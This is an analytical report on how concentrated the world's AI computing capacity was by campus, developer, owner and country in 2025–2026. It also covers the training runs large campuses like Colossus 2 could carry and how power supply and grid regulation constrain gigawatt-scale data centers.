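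The coverage estimate also implies a world total. The top five average about 1,100 H100e per megawatt. If the other tracked sites have the same average, all 99 hold about 17 million H100e. If that is 46 percent of the world's capacity, the world total is about 37 million. This agrees with the two extrapolations, which is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because the coverage estimate presumably draws on the same chip-sales data.

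A share of tracked capacity can also fall when the sites themselves have not changed. In the June 2026 edition of the data, the sites running at the end of 2025 total about 3.8 million H100e, and the top five have 44 percent of that. The share fell to 28 percent by November mostly because Epoch AI had added more sites. Its coverage had already reached 44 percent, with 86 sites, in September.

Missing sites affect the numerator much less. A missing campus would change the top five only if it had more than 250,000 H100e at the end of 2025, or more than 769,000 in November 2026. A campus that large uses hundreds of megawatts and is hard to overlook, at least in the United States.

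The June table includes a row called "TEST for cooling quantities" that should be removed before adding up the sites. It has the same values as Google's Omaha site on all seven dates and is evidently left over from checking the cooling model. It adds 65,000 H100e at the end of 2025, less than 2 percent of the tracked total, and 140,000 from May 2026. The row does not affect the top five, but it would inflate the total for Google's three Omaha-area sites at the end of 2025 by more than a quarter. The table also lists record-setting campuses both as records and as ordinary sites, so a simple sum counts them twice.

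### Two measures of concentration

The *top-five share* is the combined share of the five largest units, whether those are campuses, companies or countries. It is easy to understand and needs only five good estimates plus a total. But it does not show how capacity is divided among the five. One campus with 6 percent and four with 1 percent each add up to 10 percent, as do five with 2 percent each, but losing the largest campus would remove three times as much capacity in the first case.

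The *Herfindahl index*, which economists use to measure how concentrated a market is, takes every unit into account. It is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

H is 1 when one unit holds everything and 0.1 when ten equal units split the total. 1 ÷ H is the number of equal-sized units that would produce the same value. Because each share is squared, larger units have a disproportionate effect on H.

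For the tracked IT power in November 2026, the top five campuses contribute 0.017 to H. The other 94 sites, which average 120 megawatts, add between 0.005 and 0.029. They would add the minimum if they were all the same size, and they can't add more than the maximum because none is larger than the fifth campus. H is therefore between 0.022 and 0.046, the value it would have if all the tracked power were split equally among 22 to 45 campuses.

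The same method gives rough values for other units at the end of 2025. The first two rows of the table use the 16 million H100e in operation as the denominator, the owners' row uses all chips sold, and the last row uses a sample from early 2025.

| Unit | Largest holders | Combined share | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | Five largest | 10% | 0.002 to 0.016 |
| Developer | Five frontier developers | 38% | 0.03 or more |
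| Owner | Five hyperscalers | 71% | about 0.12 or more |
| Country | United States and China | 90% | about 0.59 |

Concentration rises at every step down the table. By campus, the world's AI capacity is barely concentrated, and H is very low even though a handful of sites supplied a quarter of what the leading developers used. Neither measure accounts for ties between units. For example, Colossus 1 and 2 count as two campuses although they had the same owner and are in the same city. Counting them as one would make Memphis the largest site at the end of 2025, with 560,000 H100e, and raise the top-five share to 12 percent.

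### xAI, Anthropic and Google

xAI had by far the most concentrated capacity of the frontier developers. At the end of 2025, its two Memphis campuses held 91 percent of the capacity it used, and the rest was probably in smaller data centers in Portland and Georgia.

The September estimates put 39 percent of Anthropic's capacity at New Carlisle, with a range of 27 to 56 percent. The share is sometimes given as half, which was a fair reading of the figures in May 2026, when Epoch AI put the campus at about 500,000 H100e and Anthropic's total at a million or more. Anthropic probably also used Amazon's campus in Madison County, Mississippi, which had another 210,000 H100e. Counting both campuses brings the share to 57 percent.

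Google had eleven tracked sites in operation at the end of 2025, with a total of about 940,000 H100e. The largest, New Albany in Ohio, held 210,000. H across those sites is 0.12, about the same as for eight equal campuses, while two equal campuses, like xAI's, give 0.5. Google's capacity is probably even more dispersed, since the eleven sites account for less than a quarter of the roughly 4 million H100e it had in operation. Some of the sites are close together, however. New Albany is just outside Columbus, where another Google site held 140,000. Counted as one campus, the two would have ranked just behind Fairwater Atlanta.

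These patterns changed during 2026. Besides its deal with SpaceX, Anthropic rented chips from CoreWeave and signed larger contracts with Amazon and Google. If its capacity grew fourfold per year, it had about 4.2 million H100e by the end of November, and New Carlisle's 818,000 were 19 percent of that. SpaceXAI's compute became more concentrated because it rented out Colossus 1, leaving its part of Colossus 2 as its only large campus capacity. Nobody outside the companies knows how SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor divide Colossus 2. Counting all 1,475,000 H100e there for each of the three would overstate their combined total by almost 3 million.

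The gap between developers and the rest of the industry may also close. OpenAI and Anthropic together used between 15 and 20 percent of the world's working capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which two developers start with a combined 20 percent and grow a third faster than the world. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent in five. Such growth would concentrate capacity in a few developers but not necessarily in a few campuses, because the extra chips could go anywhere.

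### Who owns the chips

Ownership is much more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An earlier edition showed the share rising from about 60 percent to two-thirds, so a revision can be half as large as the increase. Google owned about a quarter of the total, or 5 million H100 equivalents, and Meta owned roughly a tenth.

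Google has no campus in the top five, and SpaceXAI, which owns the largest, is not a hyperscaler. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than the five largest campuses held at the end of 2025. A list of the largest campuses can therefore miss much of the growth in capacity.

To attribute chips to owners, Epoch AI (2026) assigns all TPUs to Google, all of Amazon's own chips to Amazon, and all of Huawei's to Chinese customers as a group. Assigning all TPUs to Google was accurate until 2025 but is becoming less so, since Broadcom planned to begin selling them directly to Anthropic. A significant minority of the world's chips belong to "Other" customers, whom Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not identify.

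### Countries, and the picture in early 2025

All five of the largest campuses are in the United States, as they were at the end of 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the usual reference for national shares of total capacity, uses public data on more than 500 systems built since 2019. It found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance and China had 15 percent. It also found that companies had gained share as governments and universities lost it.

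That study describes early 2025, when Colossus 1 was the largest known site with 200,000 H100e. The largest campus in November 2026 had seven times that capacity. The study's percentages are also shares of known systems only, and secrecy probably hides more systems in some countries than in others. Sales data now make it possible to compare the capacity of the largest campuses with that of the chips sold by all the major makers.

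Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the beginning of 2024, according to New York Times figures quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*. The 2025 figure is 6 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates for 2022 and 2023 add up to 1.57 million H100e, which puts China's share at the beginning of 2024 at 16 percent. The true share was probably somewhat lower, because those estimates leave out some manufacturers and all chips sold before 2022. Even so, China's share fell sharply, because its stock grew almost fivefold while the world's grew about thirteenfold.

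Smuggling adds some uncertainty. Epoch AI found that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. At $25,000 each, $3 billion would buy 120,000 H100s, about a tenth of the Chinese total, or fewer if it also covered the servers around them.

A country's share can also depend on whether capacity is counted by location, ownership or use. The DayOne Nusajaya campus in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, had an estimated 280,000 H100e in January 2026, as much as Colossus 1. This capacity is Malaysian by location but could belong to another country by ownership or use. The June data don't include the owner or user of the chips.

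## Working out what training runs one campus can carry

If every chip at Colossus 2 worked on a single model for 90 days, the campus could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times as many as Grok 4 took. The calculation needs four numbers:

Training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Colossus 2 had an estimated 1,475,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of November 2026. An H100 has a peak speed of about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, half its 8-bit speed, so the campus has a peak of 1.46 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. At 35 percent utilization, it performs 5.1 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second. A training run that used the whole campus for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, would therefore total 4.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

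The result is proportional to each input, so Epoch AI's 1.3-fold margin of error for a record site's computing capacity gives a range of 3.1 to 5.2 × 10²⁷. Using the 16-bit speed is cautious. A run that did all its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers at the same utilization would reach 8 × 10²⁷, but developers keep some steps in higher-precision formats, and faster arithmetic leaves the chips waiting for data from memory more often.

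Utilization is harder to estimate from outside. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for the main part of training. Those figures are for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, so they may be low for Colossus 2. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* assumes 40 percent. At 15 to 40 percent utilization, Colossus 2 could carry a training run of 1.7 to 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

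The developer chooses how long to train and may not get a usable model. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that training runs can last weeks or months and that none is guaranteed to succeed.

The calculation also assumes that all the chips can work together. A 90-day run on only the first cluster at Colossus 2, about 280,000 H100e, would use 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still more than Grok 4's training required.

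### From the size of a run to the size of a site

Several laws set a threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. At 5.1 × 10²⁰ operations per second, Colossus 2 would reach it in 196,000 seconds, or a little over two days. A developer that spread the same run over 90 days would need only 37,000 H100e, which would draw about 31 megawatts at Colossus 2's ratio of 1,184 H100e per megawatt of IT power.

The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. The last column shows how many of the 37 sites that Epoch AI listed as operating at the end of May 2026 could finish the run in 90 days.

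| Size of run (FLOP) | Time on all of Colossus 2 | H100e needed for 90 days | IT power (MW) | Sites large enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 5 hours | 3,700 | 3 | 37 |
| 10²⁶ | 2.3 days | 37,000 | 31 | 36 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 11 days | 186,000 | 157 | 13 |
| 10²⁷ | 23 days | 372,000 | 314 | 5 |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP fits in a little over 200 of Nvidia's NVL72 racks. The count of 36 sites greatly understates how many sites could host one, because Epoch AI mostly looks for campuses of at least 100 megawatts and a third of that would be enough. Using less efficient chips doesn't change this conclusion much. At Huawei's Horinger campus, which has about 480 H100 equivalents per megawatt, the same run would need 77 megawatts, and the campus has enough chips for two such runs at once. A developer willing to wait eleven months could complete the run with only 10,000 H100s.

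Only five campuses can carry a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and Fairwater Atlanta falls just short. Runs at the leading edge may therefore need one of the giant campuses, unless the developer can spread the work over several sites. A list of the largest campuses is a reasonable guide to where the next record-breaking run could happen. Runs at the legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP fit in many ordinary data centers, so the list is of little use for identifying who could cross it.

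### How large real runs have been

The training compute estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is among the largest published for any model. But Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had limited data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025.

One reason to estimate a training run's compute from its hardware is that developers publish less about their models. The usual method that doesn't require hardware details is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of fragments of text in the training data and by six, since each fragment requires about six operations per parameter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most compute-intensive systems. For those systems, that leaves the hardware formula, which requires the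 size of the cluster and the duration of the run.

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, shows how wide the resulting range can be. Epoch AI had better evidence about the model's training cluster and training time than about its FLOP, and estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024. At 35 percent utilization, the low figures give 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high figures give 4.9 × 10²⁶.

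The largest run to date could plausibly be anywhere from Grok 4's size to several times that, because extrapolating from past growth is risky. Compute for the largest language-model runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. If growth had continued at that pace from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached 3.4 to 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of November 2026, about what all of Colossus 2 can do in 90 days. But the trend had already been interrupted once. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full GPT generation until GPT-5, which Epoch AI concluded used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more again, since OpenAI's compute had grown relative to the size of its runs.

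### Why a campus is not one run

Colossus 2 has almost 200 times the peak speed of the cluster that probably trained GPT-4. Its users could run one enormous job on it or many smaller ones, and the available evidence suggests a mixture. Epoch AI says developers may use the sites it tracks to experiment on, train and deploy models.

The *final training run* is the one that produces the released model. Before starting it, a developer trains many smaller models to test ideas, and some large ones that it never releases. It also runs existing models to write *synthetic data*, which is text or worked solutions that the new model will train on. Inference for customers competes for the same chips.

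The formula is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, which now makes up part of most final runs. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the successful ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is inference and achieves lower utilization. Denain and Wu put the utilization of reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, so even specialists have little evidence to work from. At 5 percent, 10²⁶ FLOP of reinforcement learning in 90 days would occupy 260,000 H100e, seven times the figure in the table. Two runs with equal FLOP can therefore need sites of very different sizes.

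### How developers divide their compute

No developer publishes a breakdown for a single campus. The best evidence is about company budgets.

| Developer and period | Compute spending | Serving customers | Research and development (R&D) | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 26% | 74% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about half | about half | unknown |
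| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | at most 27% | at least 66% | unknown |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million (R&D only) | – | – | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million (R&D only) | – | – | 12.3% |

For OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI started from press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The reports drew on documents from September 2024 that include projections for the last quarter. The inference figure presumably excludes what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. Epoch AI then estimated the training cost of each released model, and the total was only about $500 million.

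Because one company in one year could be an exception, Denain and Wu repeated the exercise with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. They compared each company's spending with the estimated cost of the models it released about three months later. Final runs again made up a minority of the spending, although both companies are far smaller than OpenAI. MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40 percent of its estimated training cost. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent, but that is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes work on them.

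These are shares of spending. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

The newest figures are Anthropic's. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that 66 percent went to training, research and internal use. It took the total and the cost of serving customers from the company's prospectus, then subtracted that cost and up to $640 million for free access to Claude from the total. A year earlier, serving customers had taken up to 44 percent. OpenAI's split moved in the opposite direction between 2024 and 2025, so there is no standard split to apply to a campus. Anthropic also says that all its workloads share the same compute, and it does not disclose how it divides the R&D part between experiments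 and final runs.

R&D increasingly includes inference. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. AI 2027 predicts that a leading developer will use 35 percent of its compute for experiments and 20 percent each for synthetic data, training runs and outside customers. This forecast is not evidence of how developers divide their compute today.

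The compute available for final training runs depends heavily on how a campus divides its capacity among workloads. Over a full year at 35 percent utilization, Colossus 2 could perform 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Final runs took 7 percent of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024. The same share of Colossus 2's annual capacity would be 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about a quarter of what the campus could do in 90 days on one job.

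A developer can, however, run experiments and inference elsewhere and clear one campus for a final run. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. If half of that went to R&D and final runs still took a tenth of that half, they would have used the equivalent of 84,000 H100e all year, or 340,000 for 90 days. Fairwater Atlanta had 370,000 at the time. A company that uses only 5 percent of its compute for final runs could therefore still have a use for one of the largest campuses in the world.

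### Linking a campus to a model

SpaceX stated in its share-sale filing that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. This is the firmest public link between a campus and a named model. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in such filings. The statement does not specify how many of the chips were being used for Grok 5.

The link between GPT-4.5 and Microsoft's campus in Goodyear, Arizona, is weaker. Epoch AI treated Goodyear as the training cluster in its cost estimate and based the cluster's size on satellite images and an outside estimate. Those sources help indicate how many chips the campus had, but they cannot show which model the chips were training. Epoch AI's later site data are consistent with the link. They put Goodyear at 58,000 H100e in January 2025, within the assumed range, and a cluster of that size would have performed 1.6 to 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the estimated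 training time.

For most other campuses, the evidence shows only which developer uses the site. Epoch AI lists the companies that use each campus but doesn't name any models, and it lists no user for several sites.

If a developer can move its work around, knowing that it uses a campus gives little evidence of which model it trained there. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to assign its workloads to Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips at different cloud companies. Anthropic could test the ideas for a new Claude model on one company's chips, train it on another's and serve it from both. Its use of New Carlisle therefore does not prove that any particular Claude model was trained there.

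Dates can more easily rule out a site than confirm that a model was trained there. New Carlisle had no AI capacity in operation on 10 May 2025 and about 300,000 H100e by 23 June, so it cannot have trained any model that Anthropic had released by early May. New Carlisle had enough chips in time to train later models, but so did other sites that Anthropic was renting.

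## Judging whether power supply keeps such sites scarce

Power was hard to get in 2026, yet several developers built campuses of a gigawatt or close to it. When xAI opened Colossus 1 in Memphis in 2024, the site could reportedly draw only eight megawatts from the grid, so xAI installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026). Gigawatt sites will stay rare if few companies can find a comparable way to get power. That depends on what such a site needs, how long each part takes to get, and who pays if the plan fails.

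### What a gigawatt site needs

A few square kilometers of land are easy to find, but not near heavy electrical equipment. For two decades, developers mostly reused power infrastructure left by closed factories, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. Google's first data center, for example, stood across from a former aluminum plant. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, report that an xAI affiliate similarly bought a former Duke Energy site in Southaven, Mississippi, for Colossus 2's power plant.

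A developer that wants grid power then asks for *interconnection*, the approval and equipment that let a large user draw electricity. Engineers simulate the network at peak demand with the new load added. If a line or transformer would overload, they estimate the cost of upgrades, and the developer decides whether to continue. A second study covers the physical connection. The parties then sign an agreement, and the utility starts building. When a project leaves the queue of requests, engineers may have to repeat the studies for those behind it. Projects leave often because joining costs little and developers enter the same project in several places. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the requests submitted since 2000.

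The campus also needs its own substation and sometimes new high-voltage lines. The United States built 1,700 miles of these lines a year between 2010 and 2014, but only 180 miles over two recent years, according to a 2024 Grid Strategies report that Quartz (2026) cites.

The grid must also have enough power plants. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, calculate the room for new users as follows:

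Headroom = accredited supply − peak demand − required reserves

PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves an area from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. In its capacity auction for 2027/2028, it secured 134,478 megawatts of accredited supply, 6,517 megawatts short of its target. Accredited supply counts only what a plant can reliably contribute when the grid is short of power, so a solar farm counts for much less than its maximum output. Analysts at SemiAnalysis expect the US as a whole to run short of accredited supply by 2027. They estimate that the country adds about 15 gigawatts of it a year, while data centers alone will add 21 gigawatts of demand in 2026.

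A campus needs large transformers to lower the voltage of incoming power, and every new power plant needs them to raise the voltage of its output.

The last requirement is a contract that sets out who pays if the expected demand does not appear. Because a gas plant lasts for decades and an AI company's plans can change within months, utilities ask for deposits, letters of credit or *take-or-pay* commitments, under which the customer pays for power whether or not it uses it. The data center company Switch arranged a letter-of-credit facility worth several billion dollars in 2026 to provide such guarantees. Many utilities, however, pay no penalty if they connect a customer late.

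Utilities have reason to be careful. Lovins (2025) recalls a 1999 forecast by the US coal industry that computers and the internet would use half of America's electricity by 2020. The forecast proved badly wrong, and he warns that the current boom could lead to overbuilding that costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Waiting times and build times

| Item | Reported time | Source |
|---|---|---|
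| Study and agreement for a power plant | 34 months (median, agreements signed in 2023) | Works in Progress |
| Whole interconnection process for a power plant | 55 months in 2023, under 20 in 2005 (medians) | Works in Progress |
| New transmission | 5 to 10 years | Quartz |
| Gas turbine | 3 to 4 years | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Gas turbine, longest waits | up to 7 years | Quartz |
| Large power transformer | 128 weeks (average) | Quartz |
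| Generator transformer | 144 weeks (average) | Quartz |
| New gas plant, start to finish | at least 4 years | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues |
| Large data center | 18 to 36 months | Quartz |

The first two rows cover power plants because comparable medians for data centers are hard to find. Large electricity users wait in a separate but similar queue. Estimates of the wait for transformers vary, and NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts it at four or five years, about twice the 128-week average.

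These waits overlap, so adding them up would exaggerate the delay. But even a developer that starts everything on the same day can finish its building years before its power line is ready. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe a typical case in which a utility promises 500 megawatts for 2027, then postpones to 2029 because the equipment is not available.

The largest campuses have come much closer to their schedules. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that five would pass one gigawatt of total facility power between January and July 2026. Multiplying its later estimates of IT power by its usual ratios, 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for others, gives estimates of facility power to compare with that forecast. On that basis, by 30 November 2026 Colossus 2 had about 1,740 megawatts, New Carlisle about 1,240, and Abilene between 990 and 1,150, depending on which ratio applies. Meta's Prometheus,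 at about 810, and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, at about 760, were still below one gigawatt, although Epoch AI had called the Microsoft site a borderline case.

Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt between April and mid-June 2026, 14 to 16 months after land clearing began, compared with the 12 months xAI had planned. The sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took, or were expected to take, 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. The late campuses therefore slipped by months. Power may not have been the reason, since late chips or slow construction would have had the same effect.

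### Four ways to obtain power

Entergy is building gas-fired plants in Louisiana to serve Meta's Hyperion campus. State regulators approved the first three, which total about 2.3 gigawatts, in August 2025. Meta's contract runs for 15 years, about half the plants' expected life, so Entergy's other customers could bear some of the later costs if Meta left. To supply the plants with fuel, Energy Transfer is laying 13.2 miles of pipe that can carry a billion cubic feet of gas a day. Holbrook and colleagues expect the pipeline to enter service in February 2028, 19 months after the federal filing in July 2026. Entergy holds the pipeline contract, and Meta receives its electricity over the grid.

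Under a June 2025 agreement, Talen Energy will sell Amazon up to 1,920 megawatts from its Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania through 2042. The companies had earlier wanted to send more power directly to a data center beside the plant, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission, rejected the expansion in 2024. The new agreement sends the power over the grid instead. Buying power from an existing reactor is quick, but its output already serves other customers, who then need replacement power. Restarting a closed reactor avoids that problem, but few are in good enough condition. Constellation is restarting a reactor of about 835 megawatts at Three Mile Island under a 20-year contract that Microsoft signed in September 2024, five years after the reactor closed.

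In a newer example from Texas, Amazon plans to place a 1,200-megawatt load beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant under a 20-year contract, but the load will not reach full size until 2032.

Developers often treat on-site power as a bridge until they get a grid connection. It typically costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, according to Holbrook and colleagues. At Southaven, Mississippi let xAI run trailer-mounted turbines without an air permit for up to 12 months by treating them as "temporary" units. Opponents are challenging that exemption in federal court. In March 2026 the state's Permit Board unanimously approved a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant with 41 turbines.

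Grid operators build for the few hours of highest demand, so a campus that can reduce its load during those hours may connect before grid upgrades are finished. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved an arrangement between a 1,099-megawatt gas plant in Freestone County and a planned 760-megawatt data center beside it. The grid operator can order the data center to cut its use or switch to backup power, and the gas plant must return its full output to the grid within 30 minutes. A training run can pause if its software saves progress regularly, but its chips produce no revenue while it is paused.

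In choosing among these routes, developers mostly trade speed against risk. On-site turbines can start first, but the developer pays for the plant and its fuel supply and depends on its air permit. Utility plants take longer but spread more of the risk to other customers. The nuclear contracts are large and reliable, but only a few plants can offer them.

### Rules on payment and connection

Minimum-payment tariffs charge customers for infrastructure they requested but don't use. AEP Ohio, the utility around Columbus, won approval for one in July 2025. New data centers above 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they sign up for, for up to 12 years, including a four-year ramp-up period. A campus that reserves 1,000 megawatts and uses 500 therefore pays for 850. Virginia's regulator approved a similar rule for large customers in November 2025, with an 85 percent minimum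 for distribution and transmission. These tariffs make it expensive to reserve capacity for a campus that may never open, though they don't increase the supply of electricity.

Texas's 2025 large-load law, Senate Bill 6, applies to new users of 75 megawatts or more. It requires them to disclose duplicate requests and allows the grid operator to disconnect them in an emergency. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes draft rules under which a developer that withdraws would pay the utility's costs and recover only 20 percent of the remaining security deposit. Regulators may let developers recover more, because they also want weak projects to leave.

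The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, planned to study projects in groups instead of one by one, starting with a group called "Batch Zero". On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state utility commission to stop approving data center connections until they had audited the projects. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT postponed the Batch Zero study. Developers must disclose their ownership, public subsidies, power and water use, and measures to protect neighbors. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* reports that only 28 of 377 companies had answered an earlier state survey about power and water.

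The order does not cover sites outside ERCOT's territory or sites that generate their own power without connecting to its grid, so it gives developers another reason to install turbines. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* criticizes the order for listing what developers must submit without defining what counts as passing. The audit covers up to 300 projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). ERCOT warned in mid-August that the audit could take months (KWBU, 2026, *ERCOT says governor's data center audit could take months to complete*).

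At the time of the order, large users were asking ERCOT for 474 gigawatts. The grid's record demand, set on 22 July, was 91 gigawatts (Casper, 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*). Data centers accounted for about 90 percent of the requests, or 427 gigawatts, three times their total ten months earlier. Nobody expects developers to build all of these projects, so the size of the queue is poor evidence of a shortage.

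Most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's authority, but federal rules apply elsewhere. According to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads*, FERC ordered PJM on 18 December 2025 to offer three new services to loads beside power plants. The first provides power when it is available, until the upgrades for a full connection are complete. The second guarantees power up to a contracted number of megawatts and forbids any use above it. The third is similar to the second but doesn't guarantee the power.

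The Energy Department had proposed broader federal rules for loads above 20 megawatts. FERC responded on 18 June 2026 by ordering each grid operator under its authority to show that its rules handled large loads adequately or to propose changes, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). Sorg and Paullin (2026) note in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* that this was less than the Trump administration had wanted. FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators did not act.

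Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, reports that on 9 October 2026 FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large loads, including an interim service and rules for customers that bring their own new power supply. FERC found that PJM's proposal to cut power to large loads that lacked matching new generation intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. Developers in PJM's territory, which includes the data center clusters of Virginia and Ohio, therefore still lack settled rules for offering flexibility in exchange for a faster connection.

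### Whether developers can pay their way around the grid

The heads of the largest AI companies say power limits them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that "every data center in the future will be power-limited", and Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta would build bigger training clusters if it could get the energy. Their companies would benefit from faster permits, so they have an interest in saying this. But independent analysts partly agree. Webster and Willey (2026), in *Powering AI*, call electricity "already a bottleneck" for US data centers. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that the US AI sector would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028.

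Some headline figures overstate the power shortage. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* compares two growth rates, 19 percent a year for data center demand and 2 percent for the grid. By the article's figures, data centers used 5 percent of grid capacity in 2025, and demand that small can grow much faster than the grid for years without exceeding supply.

Epoch AI's researchers argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Their main argument is that power is a small part of the cost of an AI campus, so developers can afford expensive alternatives to the grid. A rough calculation supports this. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost of a campus at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, equivalent to about $39 billion per gigawatt of IT power. A $5 billion on-site plant would add 13 percent to the $39 billion figure.

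Waiting for the grid can cost far more. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt used for inference can bring in $100 billion a year at a gross margin above 90 percent, enough to repay the on-site power plant in 20 days. That estimate is very high, and their firm sells research on the on-site power industry. But even with a tenth of the revenue and the same margin, the plant would pay for itself in less than seven months, so a developer facing a wait of several years for the grid would still earn more by building it.

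However, developers can buy turbines more easily than they can get permits or pipelines. The applicant for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico, a campus for OpenAI with 1.3 gigawatts of planned IT power, first sought permits for two gas plants, each with emissions just below the limit that triggers a full federal review. After 7,155 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing, the applicant withdrew in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells. In August the state's supreme court halted the new permit proceeding. The gas pipeline had been due that month but did not yet have an approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028. According to ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*, consultants at Wood Mackenzie think that on-site plants and flexible connections in general face too many technical, regulatory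 and economic hurdles to fix the shortage.

Four kinds of evidence could separate the two views:

- **Idle chips.** If power is the limit, chips should pile up in storage and the time between sale and first use should grow. CoreWeave's shorter installation times in 2025 point the other way. That is only one company, and a shortage of chips could hide a shortage of power.
- **The price of speed.** One buyer of an early turbine delivery slot paid 16 percent more than the factory price, or 46 percent more with all costs included. If a whole on-site plant cost 46 percent more, the total cost of campus and plant would rise by about 5 percent. A much higher premium would suggest that even rich buyers could not get enough equipment.
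- **Opening dates.** If the grid is the main cause of delay, self-powered campuses should open sooner than grid-powered ones that started at the same time. Colossus 2 fits this prediction, but xAI may simply build faster than its competitors.
- **Completed orders.** By SemiAnalysis' count, on-site plants for AI have 75 gigawatts of binding equipment orders but will power only about 3 gigawatts of US IT capacity by the end of 2026. The grid still supplied most of the growth that year, so the ability to do without it is largely unproven.

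So far, the evidence supports Epoch AI's view for the richest developers. In January 2025, RAND's *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* projected that training could need up to a gigawatt at one location by 2028. Colossus 2 reached that size in 2026, although several companies share it and no known training run has used all of it. The International Energy Agency, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, tracks 93 large AI sites whose combined capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years. Capacity could not have grown this much if power were a hard limit.

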